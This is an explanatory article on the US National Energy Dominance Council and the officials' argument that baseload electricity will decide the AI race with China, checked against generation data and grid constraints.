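# The US National Energy Dominance Council and the argument that electricity will decide the AI race with China

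## What the National Energy Dominance Council is

The National Energy Dominance Council is a White House body that advises the president on how to raise American energy production. President Donald Trump created it on February 14, 2025, by Executive Order 14213. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum chairs it, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright is vice chair. "Energy dominance" is the administration's name for its policy of producing and exporting as much American energy as possible. The Council's leaders have argued at energy conferences and before Congress that the United States is racing China for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and can win only if it produces far more electricity, above all from coal, gas and nuclear plants. Their reason is that AI runs in data centers, which are buildings full of computers, and a single data center can draw as much power as a city.

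Trump had linked AI, electricity and China before the Council existed. In an August 2024 interview with Elon Musk, he said that AI would need about twice the electricity the country produced and named China as the main competitor, according to Grant's *Trump Electrifies AI to Compete with China*. On November 15, 2024, as president-elect, he announced that Burgum would run the Interior Department and chair a new "National Energy Council". In the statement, reprinted by Flagler News Weekly, he promised that energy dominance would "win the A.I. arms race with China (and others)", lower inflation and help to end wars. Burgum would also join the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Doug Burgum to lead new National Energy Council under Trump*.

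Burgum ran Great Plains Software, a North Dakota company that made accounting programs, until Microsoft bought it in 2001. He then became a senior vice president at Microsoft and later co-founded an investment firm, according to *One Year In* (2026), a profile of the Council by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group. From 2016 to 2024 he was governor of North Dakota, a large producer of oil and coal. Wright spent most of his career in oil and gas. Until he joined the cabinet, he was chairman and chief executive of Liberty Energy, which fractures shale wells for oil and gas producers, and sat on the board of Oklo, a start-up that designs small nuclear reactors.

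### Executive Order 14213

The order, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), fills three pages in the Federal Register. Besides Burgum and Wright, the council has seventeen members: the heads of seven other departments, the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency, the budget director, the trade representative, and the president's senior advisers on policy, the economy, security, the environment and science. Trump can add other agency heads.

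Four of the Council's five standing functions are advisory. It cannot issue a permit or overrule an agency, and the order leaves every department's legal authority unchanged. But agencies must give the Council the information and help its chair reasonably requests. Its members have stronger powers through their own departments. Burgum's leases federal land and waters for drilling and mining, and Wright's can order a power plant to stay open. The Council reports to the office of the White House chief of staff, and the order gives Burgum, as chair, a standing seat on the National Security Council, where the Energy Secretary already sits by law.

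The Council's remaining function is to recommend a "National Energy Dominance Strategy" to the president, with long-range goals that the Council is to pursue through deregulation, private investment and innovation. Trump set no deadline for the strategy, but he gave the Council 100 days, until May 25, 2025, to complete a separate list of tasks. It had to tell him what each agency could do under existing law to raise energy production. His examples were adding electricity capacity quickly, approving gas pipelines into New England, California and Alaska, reopening closed power plants, and bringing small modular reactors (compact nuclear units) into service. The Council also had to review the markets that power "American homes, cars, and factories", advise him on attracting investors and on practices that raise costs, and consult states, tribes and companies.

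The order mentions AI only once, in an opening section where Trump gave six reasons to expand energy production. "Lead the world in artificial intelligence" is the fifth, after inflation, growth, jobs and manufacturing. The order does not mention data centers or China. The opening section closely follows the November statement, starting with inflation and finishing with the end of wars, but it omits the arms race with China. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order linked rising energy demand to AI and data centers, but mentioned China only as a supplier of critical minerals. At the signing ceremony, however, Burgum told reporters that the country was in an AI arms race with China and that "the only way we win is with more electricity", according to Geo News' *Trump sets up energy council to compete with China in AI*. The order by itself is therefore weak evidence that the Council existed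 for the sake of AI, since its wording would justify an oil export terminal as readily as a power plant for a data center.

Trump called for "all forms of reliable and affordable energy production", but his list of resources omits wind and solar. It includes crude oil, natural gas, several petroleum products, uranium, coal, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals.

One of the 100-day tasks was a plan to "raise awareness on a national level" of matters such as the urgency of reliable energy, the jobs in the energy sector and the security risks of removing reliable sources. Making the case to the public was therefore part of the Council's mandate from its first day. This is useful context for its leaders' testimony in Congress and their speeches at CERAWeek, the energy industry's annual conference in Houston. The White House started early, publishing praise from groups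 such as the National Association of Manufacturers in *National Energy Dominance Council Paves Way for Unleashing American Energy* (2025) that February. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Burgum told the Hill & Valley Forum, a meeting of technology executives and politicians, that spring that the Council's agenda included not losing the global technological arms race.

### Power, energy and "baseload"

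The officials' argument uses a few terms from the electricity business. Power is the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a data center uses it, and for large plants it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). Energy is the total produced or used over a period, and for a whole country it is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A data center that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 TWh.

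A plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver, and few plants deliver that much all year. American nuclear reactors average around 90% of their capacity. A solar farm averages perhaps a quarter, so one gigawatt of solar panels generates roughly 2.2 TWh a year. Comparing two countries by the gigawatts they have built can easily give a different answer from comparing them by the terawatt-hours they generate.

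Annual totals also don't show when electricity is generated, which matters because grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. Baseload power comes from plants that run around the clock, and officials use the term for coal, gas and nuclear power. JD Supra's *Trump Administration Outlines Plans for a ‘Golden Era’ of American Energy*, a legal summary of the administration's early plans, also counted hydropower. Dispatchable power comes from sources that operators can turn up or down on demand, such as gas plants, hydropower and batteries. Intermittent power comes from sources that depend on the weather, such as wind and solar.

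These categories overlap. A gas plant can be both baseload and dispatchable. A battery generates no electricity, but it can store a solar farm's output for the evening. Trump's order uses the word "reliable" six times without defining it. Reliability is not one of these categories, since a coal plant meant to run steadily still delivers no power when its boiler is broken.

### How the Council works

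The Council had trouble settling on a staff. *Trump taps McPherson-Smith as executive director for national energy council* (Bikales, 2025) reported on March 5 that its first executive director was Oliver McPherson-Smith, from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute. He left the same month. *White House energy adviser departs as Trump reorders US agenda* (Dlouhy and Natter) reported that the Council's staffing, organization and authority were still being decided, and that possible recusals complicated hiring energy experts. By April 1, the staff was run by Jarrod Agen, a Burgum aide who had worked in communications for Lockheed Martin and for Vice President Mike Pence (Richards and Bravender, 2025, *Senior Burgum aide joins White House energy council*). His *Public Financial Disclosure Report (OGE Form 278e)* (Agen, 2026) dates his appointment to April 7. He was still director in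 July 2026.

Cai and Lefebvre explained in *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council* (2025) that the Council was modeled on the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, small White House staffs that coordinate departments and run few programs themselves. Richard Goldberg, who helped set up the Council and left after some months, told them that the goal was to get projects started in days instead of years. Agen gave the fullest account of the Council's methods in September 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *The National Energy Dominance Council* (CSIS, 2025), he called it a "start up within the White House" and said he had hired from oil and gas, coal, mining and nuclear companies because he did not want "a bunch of academics".

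The staff's backgrounds are a little more mixed than that. Brittany Kelm, who handles oil and gas, worked for Shell and Valero. But Blake Deeley, a deputy director, came from the American Clean Power Association, a trade group for wind, solar and storage companies, and Nick Elliot, who works on the grid, once worked at Brookfield Renewable (Bravender, *18 Trump energy, enviro officials to watch in 2026*, 2026).

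Kelm described the Council's daily work in an August 2025 podcast, which Spring reported in the Washington Post article *White House Offers ‘Concierge’ Service to Fossil Fuel Firms, Official Says*. When a company that wants to build something such as a pipeline comes to the Council, the staff introduce it to the political appointees at the agencies that control its permits. If an application stalls, the staff find out where and press the agency to move it. Kelm called this "concierge, white glove service" and gave the example of an unnamed company that got an approval in four days instead of the 45 it would once have taken.

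The service has limits. At an event for the Council's first anniversary, in February 2026, Burgum listed its priorities as critical minerals, power supply, oil and gas, and power lines and gas pipelines. *Trump's 'energy dominance' council in search of projects to champion* (Stevenson and Anchondo, 2026) notes that he did not include wind and solar. Ted Kelly of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, told Spring that renewable projects meanwhile got "freezes, delays and cancellations". Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the conservative Heritage Foundation saw nothing odd in the service or its priorities, since companies have long taken their problems to the National Economic Council and Trump had campaigned on oil and gas.

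Agen's defense at CSIS was that the country needs baseload supply and that taxpayers should stop subsidizing intermittent sources that cannot survive without tax credits. A reporter, Brian Dabbs, then asked why nuclear power, which also relies on tax breaks and federal loans, was an exception. Agen replied that nuclear was new and under-invested, would run reliably, and could use more American materials than wind and solar do. The claims about reliability and materials are at least arguable, but calling nuclear new is odd, since commercial reactors have run in the United States since the 1950s. His answer also changed the criterion from whether a source needs subsidies to what kind of electricity it produces.

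An advisory body with this much access can have more influence than its legal powers suggest. An energy lobbyist told Bravender and Bogardus that persuading an agency was no longer enough if the Council or the White House remained unconvinced (*How to lobby Trump on energy*, 2026). In January 2026 Burgum and Wright announced, in the Council's name, an agreement with governors on new power plants. In July Peter Lake, the Council's senior director of power, told a conference of federal regulators that the White House "will not tolerate continued failure" by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest (Scott, *Power Grid Architect Peter Lake Departs Trump's National Energy Dominance Council*, 2026).

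Lake, a former chair of the Texas utility commission, was the staff member who worked most closely on the AI question. He helped drive the White House proposals to connect data centers to the grid quickly while protecting other customers from the cost. He left at the end of that month, and the White House had not chosen a successor when *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump’s Energy Dominance Council* (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2026) reported his departure.

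A later president could abolish the Council with a signature. Representative Buddy Carter (2025) proposed writing it into law in the *National Energy Dominance Council Act of 2025*. A later president could also reverse the Council's policies, which is why Agen described changes to permitting law as probably his top priority. The journalist Claire Carter (2026) reported in *White House energy director urges Congress to pass permit reform bill* that, on December 1, 2026, the House was due to vote on advancing a permitting bill the Senate had already passed, and the White House energy director was urging Congress to pass it.

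### Secrecy and the missing strategy

When the 100 days ended, outsiders could see little of what the Council was doing. In *‘Black box’*, Anchondo and Stevenson (2025) reported that they could find no website for it. They asked the Interior Department who worked there, how often it met and what it was working on, but got no answers. An Interior spokesperson replied only that prices for many goods and services had fallen and that the Council was "delivering big wins". Roger Pielke Jr. of the conservative American Enterprise Institute called the Council a "black box", though he thought this opacity was typical of the whole administration. Jeremy Harrell, who heads the conservative clean energy group ClearPath, offered a better defense, saying that the Council was less about reports than about "direct action" by agencies.

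Part of the complaint is now out of date. Agen and his colleagues have spoken in public, six of them at the anniversary event, and reporters have published their names and careers. The Council also has an official page, the Department of Energy's *About NEDC*. As of June 2026, though, the page contained little more than the functions copied from Trump's order and a list of related orders. It had no staff list, meeting dates or recommendations.

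The strategy was still listed as a task, with no mention of a finished text. Tiber Creek Group did not include a strategy among the accomplishments it credited to the Council in May 2026. More than a year after the order, no public sign of one had appeared. An unpublished strategy may exist, since the order requires the Council to give it to the president but not to publish it.

In October 2026 Elder still complained in the New Republic article *Trump's Energy Council Is a Massive Sham* (2026) that the Council "operates in secrecy". He also held Trump to his campaign pledges to halve electricity prices and bring gasoline below $2 a gallon. Elder wrote that energy prices had risen by nearly 7 percent since Trump's return to office, faster than inflation. In September 2025 Agen had boasted of the cheapest Labor Day gasoline in five years, but Elder wrote that a gallon cost $4.37 on average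 by early October 2026. Gasoline prices are a poor measure of the supply of electricity to data centers, and no White House council controls them, but Agen and the Interior Department had offered falling prices as proof that the Council was working.

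## How officials argued that electricity decides the AI race

Burgum and Wright made their case across speeches, interviews and hearings from January 2025 on. Together, their statements form a six-step argument, and Burgum had stated most of the steps before the Council existed.

1. AI turns electricity into intelligence. At his Senate confirmation hearing on January 16, 2025, Burgum said that the country needs electricity for manufacturing and that "AI is manufacturing intelligence", according to the official transcript, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Burgum Nomination* (2025).
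2. More electricity therefore yields more intelligence. "The more energy invested, the more intelligence produced," Wright told CERAWeek on March 10, 2025. His text is in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers Keynote Remarks at CERAWeek 2025* (2025).
3. The country with the most intelligence gains economic and military power. Burgum said in January that producing less of it than America's adversaries would affect "every job, every company, and every industry". In March Wright called AI's likely effects on defense transformative.
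4. China is adding electricity faster. In early May 2025 The Washington Times quoted Burgum as saying that "China is winning on electricity", although he thought the United States was ahead in technology.
5. The United States must therefore add more. Burgum told reporters at the signing ceremony for the Council, on February 14, 2025, that this was the only way to win.
6. The new supply must be baseload. "Without baseload, we are going to lose the AI arms race to China," Burgum said at the January hearing.

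Only the last step concerns a particular kind of power plant. The first five, if true, would support any source that companies can build in time, including solar farms. To argue for more baseload power rather than just more electricity, the officials also had to assume that the grid cannot take much more intermittent power, and their critics in Congress mostly disputed that assumption. The second step, that the country with more power gets more intelligence, holds only if the two countries are otherwise equal, because more efficient chips and models produce more AI from the same electricity.

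### The confirmation hearing

Burgum brought up the AI race in January when senators asked him about permits. Senator Steve Daines of Montana wanted permits for three coal mines. Burgum replied that the delays were part of a larger crisis, a shortage of electricity and especially of baseload, and then turned to China. When Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia asked about slow permitting, Burgum responded with the comparison with manufacturing.

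Burgum gave the fullest version of the argument when Senator John Hoeven of North Dakota asked how the planned council would achieve energy dominance. Burgum replied that the AI revolution would happen during Trump's term and would affect America's ability to compete with every other power. He said that from January to June 2023 China had approved new coal plants at a rate of over two a week, and that it was going to "create more electricity, produce more AI". He added that "this could be how we lose the cold war".

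At this stage he still argued for a balance between electricity sources. He said that about 95% of the projects waiting to connect to the grid were intermittent, and that tax incentives had tipped the system too far toward such sources. He told Senator Angus King of Maine that the country needed an "all-of-the-above strategy".

The senators who objected disputed which fuels to use but did not challenge the argument about the AI race. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii cited former defense secretaries James Mattis and Chuck Hagel on the security risks of climate change, and said that burning more fossil fuel could cause wars. Burgum answered that carbon capture could deal with the emissions. King pointed out that Burgum's home state, North Dakota, got about 36% of its electricity from wind.

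Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada asked whether renewables with batteries weren't themselves baseload. "Yes, that is certainly the future," Burgum said, but he thought grid-scale storage was still a few years away. His answer made the sixth step of the argument depend on timing, and that step gets weaker as companies install more batteries.

### CERAWeek, March 2025

Wright spent most of his CERAWeek speech attacking the Biden administration's climate policy and defending natural gas, and turned to AI at the end. He said it was critical for America to lead the AI race because AI would transform defense. The country had the talent, the innovative spirit and the companies to win, he said, but these "won't matter if we can't deliver the energy". He also said that demand for intelligence is unlimited, so demand for energy will be too. That doesn't follow, because people may want unlimited intelligence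 and still buy only as much as they can afford. Wright himself worried about electricity prices, which he said had risen more than 20% in four years while demand grew only about 2%. He called this "a train wreck waiting to happen" as demand took off.

He mentioned China once, well before he got to AI, saying that it uses nearly three times as much energy in manufacturing as the United States. He used the comparison to argue that America had sent too many of its factories abroad. He didn't say who else was in "the AI race" when he spoke of it.

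Two days later, Burgum told the conference that the United States could win the "AI arms race with China" only if it had electricity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Bosses Shrug Off DeepSeek to Focus on Powering AI Boom* (2025). He also said that the administration saw two existential threats, an Iranian nuclear weapon and a Chinese victory in AI, and that global warming was not one of them. In the same speech, he thanked the oil and gas industry and called companies that drill on federal land his department's customers, according to NBC Miami's *Trump administration sends a clear message to the oil and gas industry* (2025).

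Wright's audience already largely agreed with him. Webb and Plautz (2025) reported in *CERAWeek* that, on the day of his speech, energy and technology leaders warned investors and regulators that the country must generate far more electricity to lead in AI. DeepSeek, the Chinese company in Bloomberg Law's headline, had recently made investors doubt that AI would need so much power, but the executives in Houston did not change their view. Many of them sell fuel or build power plants, so their agreement is weak evidence for the argument.

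### The budget hearings of 2025

In May, Burgum made the argument to the House and Senate appropriators working on his department's budget. Over two days he praised coal and stressed the unreliability of renewables, according to Axios' *Burgum emphasizes coal and downplays renewables* (2025). On the first day, May 20, he told the House panel that the country would have "plenty of time" to deal with any change in temperature if it solved Iran's nuclear program and AI. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Interior Secretary Downplays the Risks of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the exchange.

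Burgum worded his case most carefully in his written testimony for the second day, *Statement of Secretary Doug Burgum* (2025). He wrote that China's leaders know the race "will be won by the country with the best technology and most electricity". He said the United States had a slight lead in AI software but had to catch up on baseload electricity, and he blamed the previous administration's "Climate Extremist policies" for the lag. He argued that keeping coal plants open would help the country win, and proposed saving $80 million by ending his department's programs for "intermittent" energy. He gave no figures for how much electricity either country produced or how much AI would need.

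On June 11 Burgum repeated the point about coal to the Senate energy committee. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who wrote the clean energy tax credits that House Republicans were trying to cut back, responded by quoting John Ketchum, who had said he needed electrons "from any possible source". Ketchum runs NextEra Energy, a power company that owns gas plants and is also a very large developer of renewables. Burgum replied that the House bill put reliable and affordable power first, and that some renewables were "intermittent and expensive". The exchange is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The President's Budget Request for the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026).

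Wright testified before the same committee a week later, on June 18. "The next Manhattan Project is clearly AI," he said in his opening statement. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the committee's senior Democrat, had already used the comparison to criticize Wright's budget. It would cut the department's Office of Science by 14% and ARPA-E, its agency for early-stage energy research, by 57%, and Heinrich said these offices did the department's major AI research. Wright didn't really defend the cuts. He told one senator that it hurt him to cut science, and another that he wanted more money for AI at the national laboratories than the budget proposed. The Manhattan Project comparison therefore reflects Wright's sense of urgency better than the administration's spending request.

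As in March, Wright spoke of winning the AI race without naming the opponent. He mentioned China elsewhere in the hearing, saying that it builds nuclear plants for a third of the American cost in a quarter of the time. Asked about coal research, he said that the country needed extra power to win the race and that the first thing was to "stop digging the hole", meaning stop closing coal plants with years of use left.

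Wright also gave a fuller defense of the sixth step than Burgum had. His example was the evening in January 2025 when demand peaked on the PJM grid. Gas supplied 44% of the electricity, coal and nuclear 22% each, wind 2% and solar nothing. He argued that the region would have needed exactly the same conventional plants if it had no wind or solar, so renewables could only add to the cost. The example supports the claim that a grid needs plants it can count on after dark in winter, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that those plants must run around the clock. Wright left out the fuel that wind and solar save during the rest of the year and did not consider what batteries could have supplied that evening.

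Earlier in the hearing, Wright had said that adding wind and solar was guaranteed to make a grid more expensive. Heinrich replied that he paid 10.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a national average he put at 17.1, and that his utility's mix was 35% solar, 15% wind and 15% batteries. Wright asked whether those were shares of capacity or of energy produced. They were shares of capacity, so they don't show how much of Heinrich's electricity came from the sun and wind, but the low price still counts against Wright's claim. Heinrich also argued, partly from Ketchum's figures, that the officials' preferred sources could not grow fast enough. He said that keeping every coal plant open would preserve only about 40 GW, and that a backlog of five to seven years for gas turbines would limit new gas plants to perhaps 75 GW by 2030.

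King accepted that electricity demand would grow enormously and asked why the budget then cut the Grid Deployment Office by 75%. Wright called the cut part of a reorganization. These exchanges are in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The President's Budget Request for the U.S. Department of Energy* (2026).

### "The real existential threat"

Burgum made his best-known statement of the argument on September 10, 2025, at Gastech, a gas industry conference in Milan. With Wright beside him, he told reporters that "the real existential threat right now is not a degree of climate change" but the possibility that the country could lose the AI arms race for lack of power. He said rising temperatures were "all solvable" and winning the race was "what's going to save the planet" (Schonhardt and Hiar, 2025, *Burgum*).

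He had been less certain in April, when he said at a summit in Washington that the real existential threat was "perhaps" a nuclear weapon or losing to China in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*. In Milan he left out "perhaps" and named only losing to China in AI.

It is hard to tell what he meant by "existential". In January he had spoken of jobs, national security and a lost cold war, which are serious matters but would not end the country. A military meaning was clearer that October, at an event with Burgum held by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. The opening remarks linked the Council's mission to America's capacity to deter and, if necessary, defeat the Chinese Communist Party (FDD transcript, *Powering U.S. Energy Dominance with Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum*, 2025).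 When Schonhardt and Hiar asked the Interior Department how the race threatened people's existence, spokesperson Aubrie Spady did not answer and called their questions "sensational and ill-informed".

The comparison also understated the climate threat. In April Burgum had described it as one degree of warming in 2100, but the planet has already warmed by at least 1.2 degrees Celsius. Even a correct ranking of the two dangers would not settle which fuel to use. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Schonhardt and Hiar that anyone who believed the race was existential should want more of every energy source. Neil Chatterjee, a Republican who once chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, had similarly argued in April that the country needed fossil fuels to win but could not win with them alone.

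At Gastech, Burgum also made a second argument linking electricity to AI, this one based on price. He said trillions of dollars of investment would flow to places with cheap electricity, according to Energy Connects' *United States wants to win the AI race with affordable, reliable energy* (2025). In June he had told Daines that a company with $10 billion to spend on a data center would choose a state like Montana for its cheap power. This argument is easier to defend than the one about manufacturing intelligence, since investors do compare power prices. But it implies that all power sources, including baseload plants, should be judged on cost and speed.

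### Into 2026

By the spring of 2026 the United States was at war with Iran and gasoline prices were climbing. At an April hearing on the next budget, Burgum again called renewable energy unreliable and expensive, and House Democrats were most concerned about his efforts to sideline it, according to E&E News' *Takeaways from Burgum's Hill appearance*. In her office's statement *Ranking Member Pingree Blasts Burgum for Sabotaging Renewable Energy*, Chellie Pingree of Maine, the panel's senior Democrat, accused the administration of sabotaging renewable projects while prices soared.

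Burgum presented the same budget to the House Natural Resources Committee on May 13, with a written *Statement of Doug Burgum* (2026). The committee's Democrats had already used the rivalry with China against him, accusing him in *Natural Resources Democrats Grill Interior Secretary Burgum* of dodging questions about "ceding renewable energy dominance to China".

Later that month Burgum spoke to the oil industry in Bismarck, North Dakota. He called the Iran war a "gift to the world" and said data centers could be the "greatest thing" for the state's coal and gas producers. He said they could turn gas into electricity and electricity into intelligence, then send it out by fiber-optic cable, which he said nobody had yet worked out how to protest against. He dismissed worries about data centers' water use as a "red herring" and said the centers would lower consumers' bills, according to News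 From The States' *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war ‘gift to the world’* (2026). In 2025 he had described intelligence as something the country must make to stay ahead of China, but in Bismarck he presented it as a new market for North Dakota's gas.

The national security version of the argument had meanwhile spread to Congress. In June 2026 Representative Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House science committee, opened a hearing on the Energy Department's budget by saying that keeping the technological lead over China "requires expanding reliable baseload power generation" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*).

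### Necessary or decisive?

Babin treats baseload power as necessary for America to keep its lead. A stronger claim is that electricity decides the race, so the country with more of it wins. If that is true, the United States needs to exceed China's total. But if electricity is only necessary, the United States needs just enough to run its data centers, and matching China's total would not help it in the race.

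Most of the officials' statements make only the weaker claim, that electricity is necessary to win. Burgum said at the signing ceremony, at CERAWeek and at Gastech that the country can win only if it has the electricity, and his January warning about baseload makes a similar claim. Wright's remark that talent and companies won't matter without energy also treats energy as necessary, but it assumes that talent and companies matter too. A country could have enough electricity and still lose to a rival with better models.

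Burgum came closest to the stronger claim in his answer to Hoeven, where he reasoned from more electricity to more AI to a lost cold war, with "could" as the only qualification. Wright said that more energy produces more intelligence. Taken literally, that would also imply the stronger claim, because the biggest producer of electricity would get the most intelligence, but Wright did not draw that conclusion.

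Burgum's written testimony of May 2025 said that the winner would need the best technology and the most electricity, a stricter condition than having enough electricity. In a spoken budget statement, recorded on Dailymotion, he similarly said that the race would be won "not only by technology, but by electricity production". But by his own account, the United States was slightly ahead on software and China was ahead on baseload power, so neither country met both conditions. To identify a winner, he would have had to show how much electricity AI needs and whether a shortage was holding American companies back.

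## Whether electricity supply decides the competition with China

Burgum was right that China is ahead on electricity. It generated 10,575 TWh in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The United States generated about 4,522 TWh, including 93 TWh from rooftop panels and other small solar systems, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. China therefore generated 2.3 times as much electricity, but for about four times as many people.

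China's lead in electricity generation is growing. American generation rose 3% in 2025, according to S&P Global, and China's rose 4.8% from a much higher base. The table also draws on EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) and pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 4,522 TWh | 10,575 TWh |
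| Increase over 2024 | about 130 TWh | about 480 TWh |
| Capacity at year's end | 1,281 GW | 3,891 GW |
| Solar added | 27 GW | 315 GW |
| Wind added | 6 GW | 119 GW |
| Fuel-burning plants added | 5 GW (gas) | about 91 GW (all fuels, minus closures) |
| Batteries added | 15 GW | not in the capacity total |

China's solar figure includes rooftop panels and the American one doesn't, so the real gap in solar is somewhat smaller. It is still enormous.

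Most of China's extra electricity came from sources that Burgum and Wright play down. Output from its wind, solar, hydropower and nuclear plants rose by about 535 TWh, more than the whole national increase, while its thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, produced 0.7% less than in 2024. Nuclear power contributed a small part of the increase. Chinese reactors generated 485 TWh in the year, compared with roughly 800 TWh from American reactors.

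Chinese coal power recovered somewhat in 2026, with plants generating 3.4% more electricity in the first half of the year than a year earlier, according to *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026), a review by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) and Global Energy Monitor, two research groups that track power plants. Coal's share of total generation still fell to 49.7%, its first time below half, according to Chu's *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

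China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. But the average plant had run for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power since January, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025. China's capacity has been growing faster than its output because solar panels generate power for only part of the day.

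### The 93 gigawatts of coal

In September 2025 Burgum told the television channel Newsmax that "China added 93 gigawatts of coal power last year", according to the radio station WJBC.

Burgum's figure is about three times too high. In 2024 Chinese companies started building 94.5 GW of coal plants, but only 30.5 GW entered service, according to CREA's *When coal won't step aside*, an earlier edition of the same review. His figure is so close to the amount started that he probably mistook construction starts for finished plants. His January example, of China permitting two coal plants a week, counted permits, which come even earlier. A separate tally by the analyst Caroline Wang, reported by the Delaware Valley Journal, also rules out his figure. She found that China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, of which coal and gas together made up 54 GW.

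Burgum's claim was wrong about 2024, but he was right that China is still building coal plants on a large scale. Construction starts in 2024 were China's highest since 2015 and made up 93% of the world's total, and plants under construction usually get finished. China's thermal capacity grew by about 91 GW in 2025, though that includes gas and other fuels, and 30 GW of coal capacity entered service in the first half of 2026.

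The difference matters more for Wright's conclusion that America needs baseload plants to keep up. In 2025 China had 6% more thermal capacity than the year before but got slightly less electricity from it. On average, its thermal plants produced a little under half of what they could have, well short of the 70% that the EIA uses as a rule of thumb for baseload operation. China's thermal fleet is therefore a poor example of growth through baseload power, though it better supports Wright's narrower point that a grid needs plants it can call on after dark.

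China did not build all this coal capacity for AI, either. CREA found that coal-mining companies backed more than three-quarters of the capacity approved in 2024. Local governments justified many projects as economic development. *Why China is still building new coal*, a Carbon Brief guest article (2025), noted that the country already had many underused coal plants and was adding enough clean energy to cover its rising demand.

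### From one data center to a hundred gigawatts

A 1 GW data center uses 8.76 TWh a year, which is 0.19% of American generation and 0.08% of China's. Either country could therefore supply one with no visible effect on its national total.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW of power by 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, put the figure at 100 GW by the end of the decade if current growth continues.

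| AI data centers running all year | Electricity used | Share of US generation in 2025 | Share of China's generation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8.76 TWh | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| 50 GW | 438 TWh | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| 100 GW | 876 TWh | 19.4% | 8.3% |

The shares are upper limits, because data centers rarely draw their full power all year and both countries will generate more by 2030. Even so, they support the officials' claim that AI could strain the American grid. It would be hard for the United States to add a fifth to today's output within a few years, since its generation grew by only 3% in 2025. China could add the same amount of electricity in less than two years at its 2025 pace.

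The highest forecasts may well be wrong. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects all the world's data centers to use about 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, according to Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026). If American AI alone used 876 TWh, only about 74 TWh would be left for all other data center use worldwide. The IEA also expects the United States and China together to account for nearly 80% of the growth, or about 370 TWh over five years. China added more than that to its generation in 2025. If the IEA is right, neither country is close to running out of electricity for AI.

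### Getting power to the site

A national electricity surplus does not help a data center if its local substation has no spare capacity. Before a large customer can connect, the utility has to check that the nearby lines and transformers can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) says the problem for buyers is whether utilities can deliver firm power to the right regions, substations and transmission corridors. Ostrovsky likewise says connection points are the bottleneck for AI companies, which have responded by generating their own power on site, usually with gas.

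Timing matters as much as location. The American grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest evenings, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. According to Ostrovsky, the grid could free up 76 GW for data centers if they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. That is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. He adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. In Texas, solar farms have made midday power cheap relative to evening power. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the 1 p.m. price fell from 93% of the day's highest hourly price in 2020 to 39% in 2025.

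China has the same problem on a larger scale. CREA estimates that its grid failed to use 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, partly because long-term contracts reserve much of the market for coal plants. The unused electricity, which counts toward China's potential supply, could have run 41 one-gigawatt data centers for a full year.

### Delays and costs

The officials' case is more persuasive if it is about speed. American companies can buy the best chips and train the best models, but chips are useless without power and lose value as newer ones come out. If a company waits two years for a grid connection, its chips lose much of their value, and a Chinese rival with worse chips but no wait could catch up in the meantime.

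Two papers from CSIS, the think tank where Agen described the Council, support this version of the argument. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats power supply as the tightest limit on American computing. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* goes further and proposes that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by improvements in hardware, software and operations. Because those improvements can make up for having less power, the rule does not imply that the biggest electricity producer wins.

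Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given", according to Fortune (2025). In the United States, by contrast, Goldman Sachs has warned that the fragile grid could severely limit the AI industry's growth, according to the same article.

Figures on actual delays are scarcer. The investment firm Stonepeak wrote in *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* that 26% of the data center capacity expected the year before had been delayed, and that only about 5 GW of the 16 GW due in the current year was under construction. It also said that Microsoft had an $80 billion backlog of cloud computing orders it could not fill for lack of power. That is the most concrete sign that an American AI company has lost business to a power shortage. But Stonepeak was arguing for investment in the grid,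 and a lack of equipment, permits or money also delays data centers, so not every delay can be blamed on electricity.

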